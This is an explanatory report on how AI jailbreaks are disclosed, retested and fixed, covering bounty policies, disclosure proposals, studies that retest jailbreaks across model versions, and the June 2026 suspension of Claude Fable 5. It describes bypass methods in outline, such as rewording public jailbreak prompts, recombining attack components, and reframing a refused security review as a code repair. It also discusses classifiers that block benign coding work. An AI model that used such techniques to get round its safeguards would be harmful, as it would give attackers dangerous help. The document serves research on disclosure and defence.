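A company's published policy is good evidence of the terms a researcher faced on a particular date, such as a promise not to sue or a required NDA, and archived copies can show when those terms changed. The policy is much weaker evidence of how the company handles the reports it receives.

The coding company Cursor does not mention AI flaws in its policy, but Piao and colleagues found that it had patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. They classed Cursor as "silent", along with 114 other companies, some of which may also handle AI reports well.

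A reassuring statement can be misleading too. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises to take every report seriously. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of what he describes as step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Someone may have read the report and acted on it without telling him, but the promise gave him no way to find out. His case alone is not enough to establish how xAI treats other people who send reports.

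The audit had no access to internal testing or the rules of private bounties. Researchers could test companies' conduct directly by sending each one equally serious jailbreak reports and recording the replies, much as Gamero-Garrido and colleagues did with requests for permission. Companies could also publish how many jailbreak reports they receive, what grades they give them and how long they take to respond.

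### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three companies. Under their proposal, the report would go through these steps:

1. The researcher proves their identity, accepts a limited NDA and submits one report.
2. The clearing house grades the jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking whether the answers are really dangerous.
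3. It informs all three companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and sets an embargo long enough for a repair.
4. The companies share data that helps them to train their safety classifiers.
5. After the embargo, the researcher can publish with credit and receives a bounty from a fund that the companies pay into.

The clearing house would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks it receives, how severe they are and how long each model's developer takes to fix them. These figures would allow the kind of comparison economists have made with software patches.

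The design has weaknesses. A collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and an organisation that depends on AI companies for money might hesitate to embarrass them. It would also have to decide what to publish when an embargo ends and a company has only partly fixed the flaw. The proposed limits on publishing full prompts would reduce the danger but make findings harder for outsiders to check.

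Mozilla's 0DIN programme buys reports of flaws in many companies' models. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak of a model's safeguards and $15,000 for a method of working out the model's weights. Someone with a dangerous universal jailbreak therefore has little financial reason to choose 0DIN over OpenAI's $50,000 bounty.

### FLARE-AI: one report, many recipients

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

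One proposal is an open-source form for reporting flaws. Its first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form ends there and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

For a jailbreak, the form then includes questions about possible misuse and the affected model. Only six fields are required. The researcher can download the finished report without leaving a copy on the server, or choose recipients from a list of developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC. The system suggests recipients and sends each of them the same report in a machine-readable format. CERT/CC can then contact the affected companies and arrange a common disclosure date, as it does for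 software flaws.

FLARE-AI could make it easier to warn several companies at once, but it cannot force them to act. A researcher who has already signed a bounty's NDA might also break it by using the system. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to more recipients increases the risk of a leak, so a careful researcher would still have to limit who receives it. Security researchers used real flaws to test early versions, but Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the system led to more reports or faster repairs.

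In the consultations, people who receive reports said that knowing whether a flaw was already public, or soon would be, was critical for setting priorities. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about this. The responses suggest that a public jailbreak can get handled before a private one, though they reflect what staff said and not a measurement of what they did.

### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

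Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer while the developer works on a repair. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 2026, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that nearly everyone agrees is undesirable, that could give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and that has a feasible technical fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses in safeguards against cyber or biological misuse.

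Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation or harmful advice about mental health. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the company before publishing. It considers whether a fix is likely soon and whether the public would be safer knowing immediately. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, keeping the flaw secret prevents users from choosing a safer product and does little to stop attackers.

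Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so if Google is right that nobody can fully fix jailbreaks, a dangerous one might not qualify. A partial fix may be enough, since the policy does not specify how complete a fix must be. Transluce can also withhold details if publishing them would do more harm than good, so a jailbreak that nobody could fix would not automatically become public.

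Transluce may decide not to warn a developer in advance if the developer offers researchers no reasonable safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against them. This gives companies a reason to improve their terms before anyone finds a flaw. But Transluce sometimes needs a company's permission to test unreleased systems, and an NDA signed in return can override the 60-day limit.

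## Whether reported and publicised jailbreaks get fixed

A company can acknowledge a jailbreak report, and even pay for it, without fixing the flaw. Outsiders can find out only by trying the jailbreak again later. The most informative way to retest is to run the same attack on versions of one company's model from different dates. Comparisons between companies are weaker evidence of a fix, because their models may never have shared the flaw.

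### Shared prompts on three versions of ChatGPT

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested a sample on three date-stamped versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The sample included 55 prompts from the 11 largest families of similar prompts and 129 from smaller families. The table shows how often the model answered forbidden questions.

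| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | With prompts from large families | With prompts from small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

The first column is high because the questions covered legal advice and political campaigning as well as malware and violence.

Some jailbreak prompts that had been public since January or February 2023 still worked almost as well in June, but by November most had failed. OpenAI had apparently added an unannounced safeguard that seems to have recognised the prompts themselves. When Shen and colleagues attached the old prompts to the sum 1 + 1, the November version still refused.

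Light rewording made many of the prompts work again. It raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%, and the most effective prompt's rate from 48% to as much as 86%. OpenAI had blocked the specific prompts well but similar ones only partly.

The figures also weakly suggest that publicity mattered. Prompts from the large families, which people had shared more widely, lost 85% of their effectiveness, compared with 75% for the small families. Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time. Some Discord users feared detection and asked others not to post prompts on public platforms, so they expected publicity to lead to a fix. But the difference between the large and small families is modest, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

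The effect of a private report from the same year is harder to trace. In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that they could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). They told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. Several other people had come across the same behaviour in early August without realising that the text was training data. Public exposure had evidently not led to a fix by the end of August, perhaps because nobody had explained why the behaviour mattered.

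OpenAI could have blocked the prompts that triggered this behaviour, but that would have fixed only one instance of the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised its training data. Nasr and colleagues concluded that standard alignment training does not remove memorised data. They judged it safe to publish after 90 days, but that does not show whether OpenAI had blocked the prompts, addressed the memorisation or done neither.

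### One jailbreak on 23 models

In September 2025 a researcher found a universal jailbreak that worked on three of four leading models, and began reporting it to the companies that had a channel for such reports. In 2026 the researcher retested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Newer models usually resisted it better, but not always.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
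|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: answered every request | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: answered none |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: nearly every request | Muse Spark 1.1: none |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99% | Kimi K3: about 20%, or none with extended reasoning |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4: among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025 | Grok 4.5: one partial answer |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: highly vulnerable | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 26 of 29 cyber requests, or 19 with extended reasoning |
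| DeepSeek | Nearly every request | Nearly every request |

The Grok result is the most suggestive because older Grok models also seemed to have become more resistant since late 2025, so SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened models already on the market. It may have been responding to this jailbreak or improving its safeguards in general, but it has confirmed neither. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report had received only an automated reply.

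The retest is limited evidence that the jailbreaks were fixed. An AI model graded the answers, and the main results come from a single run of the 179 requests. Companies also had enough time between the tests to replace their models entirely, so the results cannot show when any fix was made.

### 0DIN's catalogue

0DIN, the Mozilla programme that buys jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known attacks on each new model. Hall (2026) reported in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

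The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut the last test short, so 11 is a minimum. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot calculate success rates or tell whether the catalogue grew between tests. Hall also does not say whether 0DIN had reported these attacks to Anthropic. The decline therefore shows that old attacks were becoming less effective, but not that Anthropic was working through a list of reports.

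0DIN also has a commercial interest in the result. It runs a bug bounty and sells a scanner that tests models for known attacks, and the post advertises both. A count that never reaches zero is good for that business. The steep fall helps it less, which makes that finding somewhat more credible.

Some of the fall may reflect over-blocking. Anthropic had widened Fable 5's safety margin before launch, so the model would have refused more requests of every kind, including those in 0DIN's attacks. 0DIN did not publish a matching count of refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

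### FAR.AI's audit

The broadest comparison comes from FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, most of them from public sources, and recombined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 at random and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

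| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as a floor, not a certificate of safety.

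The audit also compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. SpaceXAI seems to have added protection for biology without fixing the general weakness. The September 2025 jailbreak had almost stopped working on Grok 4.5, but hundreds of other combinations still succeeded, so a retest of only the reported attack would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

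Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in wide circulation. They did not test this assumption, although it matches what happened to ChatGPT in 2023.

The zeros should be read with caution because the automatic grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers recognised, and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes in biology, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% there and fall below the 75% threshold. The errors were probably less evenly spread than that, since ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 still passed the threshold. Even so, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the grader missed only 11%.

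The audit also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which take more resources but work better against strong defences. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method of this general kind that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Its testers also broke GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in the same model. Claude and GPT had become resistant to low-effort recombinations of public attacks, but a skilled team could still break at least one of the two.

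The definition of a working jailbreak also matters. 0DIN counted 91 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the same model. Many of 0DIN's attacks may have worked only on milder requests, or too rarely to pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

### Minutes and hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort experts need to jailbreak a system rather than counting jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They used a publicly known flaw in the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one.

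A flaw can therefore be public and still work on a leading company's model. The rise in effort is harder to interpret, because the Institute identifies the two systems only as leading ones and does not say whether the same company made both. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the rise as a change "between model generations", but if the systems came from different companies, the figures partly measure a difference between those companies. The Institute had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by late 2025.

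### How a developer makes a fix

A developer rarely has to retrain a whole model to stop a reported jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, a team that included researchers at Anthropic, tested a quicker method:

1. The developer collects at least one example of the attack.
2. A language model writes about 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at many different harmful requests.
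3. Engineers use the imitations, along with ordinary harmless requests, to train a safety classifier that checks what users type.
4. They adjust the classifier's threshold so that it refuses no more harmless requests than before.

The team tried this on six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the classifier had learned from one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often, and unseen variants succeeded 93.6% less often. Writing more imitations helped much more than using a more capable model to write them.

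They also tried a simpler filter that looked for telltale patterns in the text. It worked well against attacks like the examples but much less well against variants. The classifier came closer to fixing the whole class of attacks.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the new defence and keep changing the attack until it works. The harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, so false alarms may be more common with other requests.

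A company that fixes jailbreaks by training on examples needs the full prompt. A private report can give the prompt to that company alone, while publishing it gives it to every company and every attacker at once. A screenshot that doesn't show how the jailbreak was done may leave the company's engineers with nothing to train on, unless they can find the conversation in their own records.

### Why variants come back

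Even after a 94% reduction in its success rate, a jailbreak can still work if someone keeps trying. If a variant used to work half the time and now works 3.2% of the time, someone who makes 20 independent attempts still has a nearly even chance of succeeding at least once. A company that tries the old prompt once after a repair, sees a refusal and closes the report could easily miss this.

A classifier also learns only from the examples it receives, so an attack that looks different enough can get past it. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose work the software developer Simon Willison discussed in June 2026, found that models themselves are poor at telling their own text from text that somebody else supplied. They expect defence against hidden instructions to remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can make that distinction. Their prediction concerns prompt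 injection, but they showed that the same confusion makes some jailbreaks possible.

Passing one jailbreak test is also weak evidence that a developer's models will pass the next. Kimi K3 completely resisted the September 2025 jailbreak when it used extended reasoning. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that a later model in the series complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under one simple attack. This attack was different from the September 2025 jailbreak, so the result does not prove that Moonshot undid an earlier fix. The UK AI Security Institute adds that when a model's weights are downloadable, its developer cannot patch the copies that people already have.

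To retest a fix properly, the tester repeats the original prompt many times, tries variants the company has never seen, and has a skilled attacker look for a way round the new defence. The tester also sends harmless requests on the same subject to check whether the company has simply made the model refuse more. The tester repeats all of this whenever the model or its classifiers change.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends keeping test prompts secret, so that developers cannot tune their models to them, and telling developers only the general cause of a failure. It also asks testers to preserve timestamps, system versions and full records for independent reviewers. Keeping the prompts secret conflicts a little with the rapid-response method, which needs at least one real example. A tester could address this by giving the company some prompts from each family and keeping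 the rest for the retest.

### Several causes at once

Old jailbreaks work less well on the best-defended models than they did in 2023. The cause is much harder to identify, because better models, new classifiers, private reports and publicity all came over the same period.

General ability explains little of why some models resist jailbreaks better than others. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Davies credits engineering investment instead. One specific ability, extended reasoning, may help. It usually weakened the September 2025 jailbreak, though it made some older Gemini models answer in more harmful detail.

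The Institute attributes the progress to safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. Companies introduced these measures over the same period, and the Institute does not estimate how much each contributed.

Private reports are another plausible cause. In 2025 FAR.AI found serious flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). A year later, FAR.AI audited models from four companies. Only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models withstood the audit, and only those two companies accepted jailbreak reports through dedicated programmes.

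One would expect that pattern if private reporting works. But a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to invite testers and open a reporting channel, so the spending could explain the pattern instead. OpenAI and Anthropic may also have learned what FAR.AI's attacks tend to look like, which would help them more in FAR.AI's audit than against other attackers. Four companies are too few to separate these explanations.

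0DIN tested Fable 5 before the suspension, so the suspension cannot have caused the fall to 11 working attacks. Earlier publicity may have contributed, since Anthropic's engineers had seen years of public jailbreaks by then. The effect of publicity is also hard to isolate for the September 2025 jailbreak. Shortly after its discovery, Pliny independently published one based on a similar idea, so a company that blocked both could have learned from either.

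Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 followed a report, a public controversy and a government order within three weeks, so it is also unclear which of them prompted it.

Companies could answer much of this question by publishing when jailbreaks were reported and fixed, along with the results of later tests, but they do not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly developers respond.

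### A comparison that could separate them

An independent group could find out with a controlled experiment. It would collect new jailbreaks that nobody had published, grade their severity and sort them into families of related attacks. It would then assign each family at random to one of three treatments:

- **Private report.** The company receives the details, and the group promises never to publish.
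- **Private report with a deadline.** The company receives the same details and learns that a general account will appear after 60 days.
- **Report with an announcement.** The company receives the same details, and the group immediately announces that a jailbreak of the named model exists, without revealing the method.

Every company would get enough information to fix the jailbreak, so any difference in speed would come from publicity or the threat of it. The deadline group would test Schneier's argument about the threat of publication. If the deadline and announcement groups fixed the jailbreak equally fast and the private group took longer, the threat alone would be enough to speed up fixes.

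The group would retest each family of jailbreaks every day, using the original prompt, some unseen variants and a set of harmless requests. It would record how long the original kept working, how many variants still worked and whether more harmless requests were blocked. A company that stopped the original within a day but left most of the variants working would get credit for speed but not for a lasting fix.

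Some jailbreaks would stop working even if nobody reported them, because companies update their models anyway. Measuring this requires a fourth group of unreported jailbreaks. Leaving a dangerous one unreported would be hard to defend, so researchers could limit the group to jailbreaks that produce mild rule-breaking, or delay reporting by a week or two. The result might then not apply to the most dangerous jailbreaks.

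The experiment has to randomly assign whole families of jailbreaks to the private or announced group, because a classifier trained on one jailbreak may block its relatives. If relatives were in different groups, a fix prompted by an announcement would make companies look faster at fixing the private group too. Assigning by family requires a larger experiment. Suppose companies fixed half of the private families and three-quarters of the announced ones within a month. With 40 families in each group, the experiment would detect that difference roughly two-thirds of the time. With ten in each, it would detect it only about a fifth of the time.

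FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models appear, which would allow an easier but weaker test. If Grok and Gemini improved sharply after the first results came out in July 2026, while similar models outside the ranking did not, that would be some evidence that public pressure led to the improvement. But FAR.AI also privately sent the affected companies full transcripts of successful attacks, so the improvement could have come from the transcripts instead of the ranking.

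## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A jailbreak report led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026. Amazon researchers wrote the report, and Amazon passed it privately to the US government. Pliny the Liberator gave a public demonstration against the same model in the same week. Anthropic responded to the demonstration with a denial and did not announce a repair.

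### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer limits on cybersecurity work, went to a small group of organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with safety classifiers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It adds that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards one" in a short initial test.

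Xander Davies of the Institute wrote on X that day that within a few hours the team had a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. He said two more days of work extended it to some multi-step tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

Pliny's demonstration also came soon after the launch. Pliny published screenshots along with what they said were the model's hidden instructions. Anthropic disputed the screenshots and told SecurityWeek that it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign of anyone getting truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

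On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models, but also competes with the company.

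Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. Simon Willison used a script he had written to detect the shutdown, and recorded it at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

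The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Lutnick relied partly on a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but he applied it to foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software does not generally count as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

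Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June. His second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The version with weaker safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests the government cared more about who used the model than about how well the classifiers worked. The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

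### Which report prompted the order

The order did not identify a jailbreak. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (carried in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

This left the cause of the order open to guesswork. SiliconANGLE first linked the order to Davies's post, then noted that the *Wall Street Journal* had traced the order to Amazon. Hall of 0DIN blamed "a single viral jailbreak", which fits Pliny's demonstration better than Amazon's report.

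Anthropic's statements suggest that findings from Amazon prompted the order. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. On 30 June it named Amazon, writing that the order came after the government learned of findings by the company's researchers. Neither statement suggests that Pliny's screenshots played a part.

The government has not confirmed this. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a congressional hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. His answer is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a call could have prompted the evaluation.

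Amazon's report may not have been the only cause. *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, published by CyberScoop, mentions that a second researcher's claimed jailbreak had reportedly alarmed officials too, so publicity could have contributed. Semafor reported worries about Chinese access to Mythos. The administration was also on bad terms with Anthropic. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to give it unrestricted use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was suing over this.

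### The dispute over the danger

The administration's case depended mainly on what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards. Without them, it was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had said could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level of Mythos and were not national security threats. Officials might therefore reasonably worry about any weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

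Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Anthropic maintained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

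Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

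If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from that result. It also seems to have overstated its case on 12 June, when it wrote that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is hard to reconcile with the malicious answers Davies had described three days earlier. The company may have meant only jailbreaks reported since the launch, or it may have judged the Institute's examples harmless in practice.

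Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, gave the only detailed outside reading of Amazon's report, which Anthropic had sent her privately before the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but repaired the code when they asked for that instead. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

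Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders have to find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. Her argument does not fully answer the government's worry, because a script that tests a fix has to attempt the attack, so it can also show an attacker that the attack works on an unrepaired system. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that these demonstrations were what troubled the company. The question is whether they went beyond what other tools offered, and Moussouris and Anthropic agree on the answer.

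Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she told *The Atlantic*, in a passage Willison quoted, that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) cites an unnamed source who suggested that hiring an expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat" might have contributed to the order. If so, asking for a second opinion made things worse for Anthropic, for reasons unrelated to the jailbreak.

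On 15 June, about 100 security professionals published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number of signatories soon rose to nearly 150. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter. Chris Wysopal of Veracode, who had commented on the St. Jude affair ten years earlier, also signed it. The signatories argued that the order took good tools from defenders while attackers could use other models, including Chinese ones. They also noted that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

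The signatures are good evidence of how much these people valued the model, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so their letter did not provide a hundred independent checks of her reading. The signatories also describe the models as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, yet complain that defenders have lost the best ones. These claims are in tension, but they can both be true if Fable 5 was the best model overall and the particular behaviour in Amazon's report was common.

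The shutdown was total over-blocking, since it blocked every harmless request along with the dangerous ones. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

### The new classifier and its price

Anthropic trained the new classifier while it negotiated with the government. Anthropic wrote that the technique from Amazon's report still got through in fewer than 1% of cases, and that in those cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. The tradeoff was more false alarms during routine coding.

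Harmless requests were involved because of the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 60 or more. If the developer blocks everything from 55 up, someone can get an answer to a harmful request by rewording it so that its score drops from 60 to 40. Blocking everything from 30 up would stop that rewording, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60. Rewording one of those so that its score drops from 35 to 25 would then count as a jailbreak, even though it unlocks nothing harmful.

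Anthropic places Amazon's finding in that last group. In its published list of what the classifiers are for, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited.** Work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use.** Work such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test it. The classifiers should block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking.
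- **Low-risk dual use.** This includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share as a safety margin.
- **Benign.** This includes debugging and fixing simple or known flaws. The classifiers are not supposed to block it, but sometimes do.

The new classifier therefore blocked more of the coding and debugging that Anthropic itself calls benign, to stop a behaviour it considers low-risk. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic showed that it could block the reported technique, but its own account of the benign work that was also blocked supports the rest of her prediction.

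The safety gain looks small if Anthropic is right about the other models. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other models could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so a blocked user might still get the same help.

The success rate of over 99% also covers only the specific technique in the report, and a retest would need to include variants of it. A retest would also need to measure the extra false alarms. Anthropic gave no figure for these, whereas Peng and colleagues, in their study of quick repairs, adjusted the classifier so that it refused no more harmless requests than before. Anthropic wrote that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That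 is reassuring about the repair, but it makes the original order harder to explain, since Kessler had named the same centre when asked who assesses such risks.

Anthropic had a new classifier in place within 18 days of the order, much faster than the 137 days St. Jude took to release a fix for its bedside monitors. But the full delay can't be measured, because it is unclear when Amazon first told Anthropic about the problem, Kahn wrote. Anthropic regarded the output as ordinary defensive work, so there is little reason to think it would have blocked the behaviour if the government had not stepped in. The pressure may have determined whether the company made a repair, as well as how fast.

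If Anthropic's assessment is correct, its engineers spent part of June blocking something nearly harmless, which would be a distortion of priorities. But the pressure came from officials and a private report, so it can't be blamed on public demonstrations. Some of the inconvenience to users was temporary. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 has a wide safety margin but raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

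### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a shared standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks were urgent and for governments to decide when to step in. The company began work on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and published an early draft soon after Fable 5 returned.

The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The draft's four axes are capability gain (what the jailbreak adds to existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. A jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts gets the top score of 4 for capability gain. That score falls if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the good ones. A technique that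 works on only one flaw gets 0 for breadth. If an assessor scores capability gain as zero, the assessment stops there.

In the draft's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. To illustrate with invented scores, the jailbreak might get 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth because it finds a single flaw, 3 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability, a total of 8. The company could then assign a higher level than the total implies, because the draft allows this for a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

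If somebody uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is 0 and the other 4 points no longer count. The model has behaved identically, but the level has changed because the same capability is now available elsewhere.

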